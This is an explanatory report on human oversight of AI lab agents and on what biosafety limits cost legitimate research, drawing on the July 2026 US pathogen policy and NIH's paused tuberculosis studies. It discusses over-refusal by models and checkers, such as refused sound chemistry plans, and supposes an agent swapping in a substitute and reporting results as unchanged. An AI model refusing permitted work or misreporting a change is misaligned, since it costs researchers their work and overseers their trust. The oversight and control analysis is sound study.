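If the overloaded reviewer catches 30% of bad requests and the less burdened one catches 90%, the software needs to select just over a third of the bad requests for review to do better than step-by-step approval. If the overloaded reviewer catches 80%, the software needs to select almost nine in ten. These rates are invented, but they show that people who disagree about step-by-step approval may be assuming different catch rates for overloaded reviewers.

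Whatever the values are, the approval screen should display the actual command and limits, not just the agent's summary of them, and laboratories should limit how many requests each person receives. PegasusAI Studio already limits its feedback question this way so that users do not learn to dismiss it, and approval requests need at least as much protection from being dismissed.

### Approving, monitoring and stopping

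"Human oversight" can mean approving work beforehand, watching it as it runs, or stopping it. A person needs different information for each.

A reviewer needs to know a study's purpose, plan, materials and likely consequences before approving it. The decision can take an hour, or weeks if it goes to a committee. A faster decision rarely helps, and an agent can often do other work while it waits.

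To monitor a study, a person needs to know what should be happening now and how reality differs. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists problems that make this difficult in biology, including silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and mixed-up samples. These problems may not trigger an error message, and a person watching a screen full of normal readings will probably miss them too. *Safe-SDL* therefore recommends interfaces that highlight anomalies and hide routine information.

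In PegasusAI Studio, a step that normally took seconds once held a machine for 40 minutes while the display showed no failure. The team added a check that flags any step running for at least ten minutes and more than five times its usual duration. The software now handles the tedious monitoring, and a person decides what a delay means.

Stopping an experiment needs much less information but often has to happen much faster. Some materials experiments use flash Joule heating, which can exceed 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to read a warning and press a button. *Safe-SDL* calls for automatic protection for such work, backed by physical devices such as pressure-relief valves that still work if the control software fails. For a reaction that warms up over 20 minutes, a person with a stop button may be adequate if someone is there and the button works, though nobody has tested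 the Toronto stop button during a physical run.

A stop can also ruin the experiment. In another AutoDNA demonstration, a test for African swine fever virus, the sample had to stay at 39°C for five minutes before each measurement. A pause at the wrong moment could change the reading. People may hesitate to stop a run if they know they will lose a week's work, so laboratories should identify points where the agent can pause without damaging the experiment, and use those points when it is unclear whether the run should continue. They also need a separate emergency control that stops the run even if doing so ruins the experiment.

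An off-switch on its own is weak oversight. At the top of the general ladder, it is the user's only control, and the user has to work out from the logs when to press it. If the logs are too long to read or the monitoring misses a silent failure, the user won't know to press it.

### A trial of the three designs

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a test called an assisted evaluation, in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen score, a user gives it a little help, then more in each round until it succeeds. This is a useful measure of how much help the agent needs, but it doesn't measure whether the user would catch a mistake. An agent that completed a dangerous task perfectly without help would get the highest autonomy level.

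A better trial would randomly assign researchers to approve every action, approve a plan with limits, or supervise an agent that is given more freedom as it builds a clean record. All would oversee the same agent in a realistic simulated laboratory, where the organisers could insert faults without hurting anyone. Some faults, such as an unsafe concentration, would be visible in the plan, while others, such as two swapped samples, would appear only during the run.

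Faults would have to be rare, because reviewers who expect one in every ten requests will read more carefully than they do at work. At one fault per 100 requests, a reviewer would encounter ten faults in 1,000 requests, so forty reviewers in each group would provide 400 chances to catch one. The analysis would have to account for some reviewers being consistently better than others. The trial should include specialists and newcomers, vary the number of requests per day, and last several weeks, because a one-day test would mostly measure reviewers while they are fresh.

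The organisers would count the faults each group caught, the sound requests it refused, the hours it spent and the useful experiments it finished. For faults during a run, they would also measure how long people took to notice them and how long the equipment then took to reach a safe state. Halfway through, they could replace the model but keep its earned level, to see whether the old record still predicts how the new agent behaves.

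If people who approve every action still catch nearly all the faults as the number of actions rises, hazardous laboratories would have good reason to accept the delay. If they start to catch fewer faults than the group approving plans, step-by-step approval would be both slower and less safe. The result could easily differ between faults in a plan and faults during a run, and a laboratory would then need a person to review the plan and reliable software to monitor the run.

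## What do the limits cost legitimate research?

Every limit described so far will sometimes stop or delay work that would have harmed nobody. Supporters of limits set in advance accept this because the escape of a virus or the leak of a patient record cannot be undone. Critics point to late medicines, abandoned projects, and access that depends on where a scientist works. Delay can also do irreversible harm, since a patient may die before a drug is ready.

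Harmful and legitimate requests can look alike. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December and August in which people might have been using its models to support biological weapons work. Two involved gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses, and such research can also serve public health. Anthropic acknowledges that intent is hard to determine. Its newest models restrict biology queries that people could misuse, and these restrictions can also affect legitimate researchers.

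### Four kinds of cost

Refused work is the easiest cost to count, because software can log each refusal and an expert can later judge whether it was right.

The harm from delays is harder to measure. A week's delay may not matter to a chemist with other experiments to run, but it can ruin a study of an outbreak that ends in a month. Agents increase the amount of work lost to a delay, because a laboratory that could have run hundreds of experiments in that week runs none.

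Some scientists hold back legitimate projects, perhaps because they expect a refusal or fear a penalty for misjudging a rule. These projects don't appear in any log, so an institution with strict rules can report very few refusals because its staff have stopped asking for permission.

Compliance also takes money and staff time. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026), a law firm's summary of the July 2026 pathogen policy, lists duties to review, certify, monitor and report. The policy also requires annual training. If a university trains 2,000 researchers for an hour each, that takes more than a full-time year of work, even if none of them handles a dangerous pathogen.

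The policy is inconsistent about which institutions need a review panel. One passage requires a panel only at institutions with federally funded research that might become dangerous. Another requires one at every institution that receives any federal life sciences money. Under the second rule, a small college with federal money to study plant growth would have to pay for a committee of five experts even though it had no research for them to review.

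### Why most flags may concern harmless work

Suppose agents make 10,000 requests, of which 10 are hazardous. A checker catches 90% of the hazardous requests and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 9 hazardous requests and about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 50 will be correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are hazardous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

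*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table keeps detection at 90% and changes only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests flagged | Hazardous requests flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 500 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 1% | About 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 9 | 47% |

Even if a checker correctly clears 99.9% of harmless requests, about half of its flags will be wrong because hazardous requests are so rare. A better model cannot change how rare they are.

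The checker may still be worth using. At the 5% rate, it flags about 56 harmless requests for each hazardous one. That is justified if the hazardous request could start an epidemic, but clearly not if it could only waste a plate of yeast. The burden on researchers also depends on how flagged requests are handled. Spending 20 minutes reviewing each one would take about 170 hours for the whole batch, while refusing them all would block 500 harmless requests.

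Agents face an extra problem because one study contains many calls. If a checker wrongly stopped just 0.1% of calls, independently of one another, a study with 465 calls, like the Toronto one, would have a 37% chance of at least one false stop. At 1%, a false stop would be almost certain. A false stop will do little harm if the agent can explain the problem and continue, but the whole study will be lost if the agent abandons the task.

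### Measured refusals and delays

The clearest recent figures are from chemistry. In the 2026 ChemTriage tests, the review system withheld approval from 63% of 32 sound synthesis plans, and the strongest model working alone withheld it from 84%. Two-thirds of the plans in the full benchmark had a fault or a gap, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a chatbot refuses an ordinary chemistry question.

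The evidence for biology is less exact. The refusals in RAND's June 2026 test of seven models came from tasks designed to show whether agents could use specialised tools. SafeScientist's came from a 2024 model given 20 deliberately risky tasks. Neither set is a sample of what working biologists ask. A good estimate would need several hundred real requests from vaccine, microbiology and toxicology laboratories, with experts confirming that each one was legitimate.

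Narrow rules seem to interfere much less with legitimate research. The gate for the Duke experiment and the Toronto software check things like voltages and queue positions, and they rarely stopped routine work. False refusals become common when a model has to decide whether a plan is wise or a purpose is good.

Delays are harder to compare because there appear to be no published measurements of how long ethics boards or biosafety committees take to review work run by agents. The July 2026 policy sets a 90-day target for its independent reviews, but actual review times may differ. The best-documented wait in the current dispute involves about 40 research projects that NIH paused in mid-2025. They were still on hold in mid-November 2026, about 16 months later.

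### The projects that NIH paused

The pauses began before the July 2026 policy. A May 2025 executive order told agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research, and NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) told scientists in June how the agency would carry out the order. By late July, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), an activist and research organisation that works on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. NIH flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension in a letter to the White House.

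Most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common methods to find genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. Some aimed to weaken the bacterium. NIH had flagged 12 of the suspended studies because they might make the bacterium resistant to treatment. According to Treatment Action Group, those studies were examining resistance that already exists in nature, and all the suspended awards had passed peer review and met existing biosafety rules.

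Sara Reardon reports in *Science* (published in Chinese translation by 科技导报) that scientists do not usually expect tuberculosis to cause a dangerous outbreak, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. This is a good argument for allowing most of the paused studies. It is weaker for any experiment that would create new antibiotic resistance, because the resulting strain would be harder to treat. Someone has to read each protocol to identify these experiments.

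NIH's own specialists had done that, drawing up a list of projects and then removing those they considered safe. Matthew Memoli, the agency's principal deputy director, overruled them, and nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies went back on the list. In a reply reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said the office had asked for every project that could fall under the definition, and that staff had "inappropriately made an assessment" of which ones did. NIH also called the pause temporary.

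NIH discarded the judgements it already had and left the projects waiting for a review process that did not yet exist. Its reply would have been reasonable if a more careful second review had followed quickly, because a broad first list is supposed to contain many false alarms.

Reardon also reports that some paused projects studied antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly. NIH has paused at least several more studies since the first group.

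### What critics of the July policy call vague

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but objects to the policy's definitions. It calls the line between "dangerous" and "potential dangerous" gain-of-function research ambiguous, and that line determines whether a project faces a funding ban or only a review.

The policy classes research as dangerous if, among other things, it has a "substantial risk" of producing one of seven listed outcomes. Research is potentially dangerous if it "could potentially" produce one, which the policy defines elsewhere as experts expecting the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Neither threshold has a number. If specialists think an experiment has a 10% chance of making a virus spread more easily, one university could reasonably call that risk substantial and drop the project, while another could send it for review.

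Both readings also require the research to threaten serious harm to society, which should protect most routine work and makes some of the criticism look exaggerated. No sensible reviewer would use the 2026 definition to stop a high-school biology class, although Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* argued that the broad terms of the 2025 order could do so. Still, scientists who risk losing five years of funding may not want to rely on a reviewer's judgment.

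SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), an excerpt from Reardon's report, quotes two experts who differ on how bad the policy is. Marc Lipsitch of Stanford University, who has long wanted stricter controls, says its possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks the government intends to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. Gronvall also points out that researchers do experiments because they often cannot predict the results.

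Lipsitch's criticism is the more useful of the two because agencies can address it by publishing worked examples. The government's intentions are harder to establish, and a vague rule can discourage research regardless of intent. Frequent changes to the definition add to the problem. Gounder (2026), in *Fauci hearing fact-check*, counts six rewrites in 13 years.

### How supporters answered

NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a statement from the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, defends the ban as a response to research that can endanger American lives. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) quotes the infection-prevention consultant Brenna Doran asking what gap another oversight committee would fill. Bhattacharya's statement in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding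 agencies would no longer assess the risks of projects they fund answers her question. An agency that wants a project to succeed has a conflict of interest when it judges the risk, and an outside body could reduce that conflict.

Supporters can also point out that the policy explicitly allows the development of essential medical products and countermeasures, but it is unclear how early in development this protection begins. It may not cover the tuberculosis researchers, who were mostly looking for targets that could lead to a drug or vaccine years later.

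Britschgi (2025) reported in September that biosafety advocates feared the administration was backing away from meaningful restrictions. For them, it is an advantage that the July definition covers new organisms, but this coverage also means that scientists can no longer look up whether a rule applies to them.

Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on facilities and training than risk prohibiting useful studies, according to CIDRAP. Better facilities would reduce accidents but do little to stop someone else from misusing a published method, so the two sides are partly arguing about different dangers.

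### What has happened since

In July, NIH said it would lift the suspension once agencies had issued their guidance and set up the independent review body. The projects could then go through the new process. Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes, with entries up to 16 November, still described them as paused. The same list includes NIH guidance on the new DNA-screening policy. NIH issued that guidance only eight days after the White House released the policy, so it can evidently write guidance quickly, although the rules for buying DNA are simpler to explain.

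Another restriction appeared in October. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) describes a research network that NIH restarted with a ban on hunting for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers say the ban conflicts with the network's purpose. The ban should not count as an effect of the July policy without evidence that the policy led to it, but it shows how a restriction can stop work before anyone proposes it, since a scientist who reads the condition will leave wildlife sampling out of the application.

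None of these cases involved an AI agent, but they matter for agents because a laboratory that turns the policy into software must choose a threshold for "substantial risk". If its lawyers choose a cautious threshold, the software will apply it to every plan, including those a human reviewer would have approved.

### Ways to reduce the cost

Exempting low-risk work saves the most effort. In the example of 10,000 requests, suppose 8,000 belong to a class that contains no hazards. Exempting that class cuts false alarms from about 500 to 100 without missing any hazards. But if the class does contain a hazardous request, nobody will check it, so exemptions suit work with a clear boundary. NIH's draft biosafety policy, for instance, would not require committee review when a doctor gives an experimental product to a single patient under federal expanded-access rules. An agent's exemption should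 end as soon as its plan leaves the exempt class.

A rule change can also reduce the requirements for some studies while adding to them for others. In November, NIH proposed tailoring each clinical study's monitoring plan to its risk, according to Harvard Medical School. It would stop requiring a monitoring board for every late-stage or multi-site trial, but would extend monitoring to all the clinical research it supports. Whether this saves time overall will depend on how much paperwork the low-risk studies need.

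Fast appeals help people whose work a checker has stopped. Suppose a reviewer looks again at all 509 flagged requests, upholds 90% of the correct flags and wrongly upholds 5% of the false ones. Refusals of harmless requests fall from about 500 to 25, while the expected number of hazardous requests that get through rises from one to about two. That increase may be too much for work with dangerous viruses, where a second reviewer could check each reversal, but accepting it is an easy choice for routine chemistry.

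An appeal also needs a deadline and a person with the power to decide. The July policy has a target for reviews but doesn't describe an appeal for scientists who disagree with the outcome. A missed deadline should send the case to someone more senior, because automatic approval would reward reviewers for ignoring difficult cases and automatic refusal would recreate the 16-month wait.

Pre-approved protocols spare later applicants from repeating a review. Under its draft policy, NIH would publish each decision to allow work with a high-risk organism at lower containment, and later projects of the same kind would need only their local committee's approval. Scientists can also see in advance what is allowed, so fewer projects go unproposed.

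Offering a safe alternative can damage the science more than a refusal if the substitute answers a different question, as SciTrace's harmless laboratory strain would have done. An agent might accept the substitute without comment and report the result as though nothing had changed. The software should therefore show the researcher the original request, the substitute and the reason for the change, and let the researcher contest it.

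Exemptions and pre-approved protocols deserve priority because they prevent unnecessary reviews, including some that would have discouraged people from applying. Appeals are still necessary, since no one can list every harmless experiment beforehand. Substitutes are best kept for cases where a scientist agrees that they can still answer the original question.

### The data that could settle the balance

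False alarms are fairly easy to measure because there are so many of them. Independent experts could examine a random sample of flagged requests, without knowing the checker's reasons, and count how many were harmless. Institutions would also need to publish how long each request waited, how many projects ended during the wait, and how many staff hours the reviews took. NIH's draft would already require biosafety committees to post their minutes. Adding each submission's date to them would show review times across American universities and take almost no extra work.

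Missed hazards are much harder to count. If the checker had missed one hazardous project, the random audits that the July policy allows would have at most a one-in-four chance of including it. Institutions could learn more by planting realistic but harmless test cases among ordinary requests and recording how many the checker caught.

Even a good detection rate does not show how much harm a limit prevented, because some hazardous requests would have failed anyway and some people would have gone to another supplier. Investigators would need to follow up confirmed cases to learn what the person intended, how close they were to succeeding and whether they tried again elsewhere. Laboratories should also report near misses, since disasters are too rare to compare from year to year.

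The review body will publish its recommendations annually, which will show how many projects it supported or opposed. Researchers could estimate how much work scientists never proposed by comparing grant applications from before and after the pauses, both for drug-resistant tuberculosis and for a similar disease whose research NIH did not pause. They could also ask scientists confidentially which projects they dropped and why. The comparison would have to account for other cuts and terminated grants that affected American infectious-disease research during the same period.
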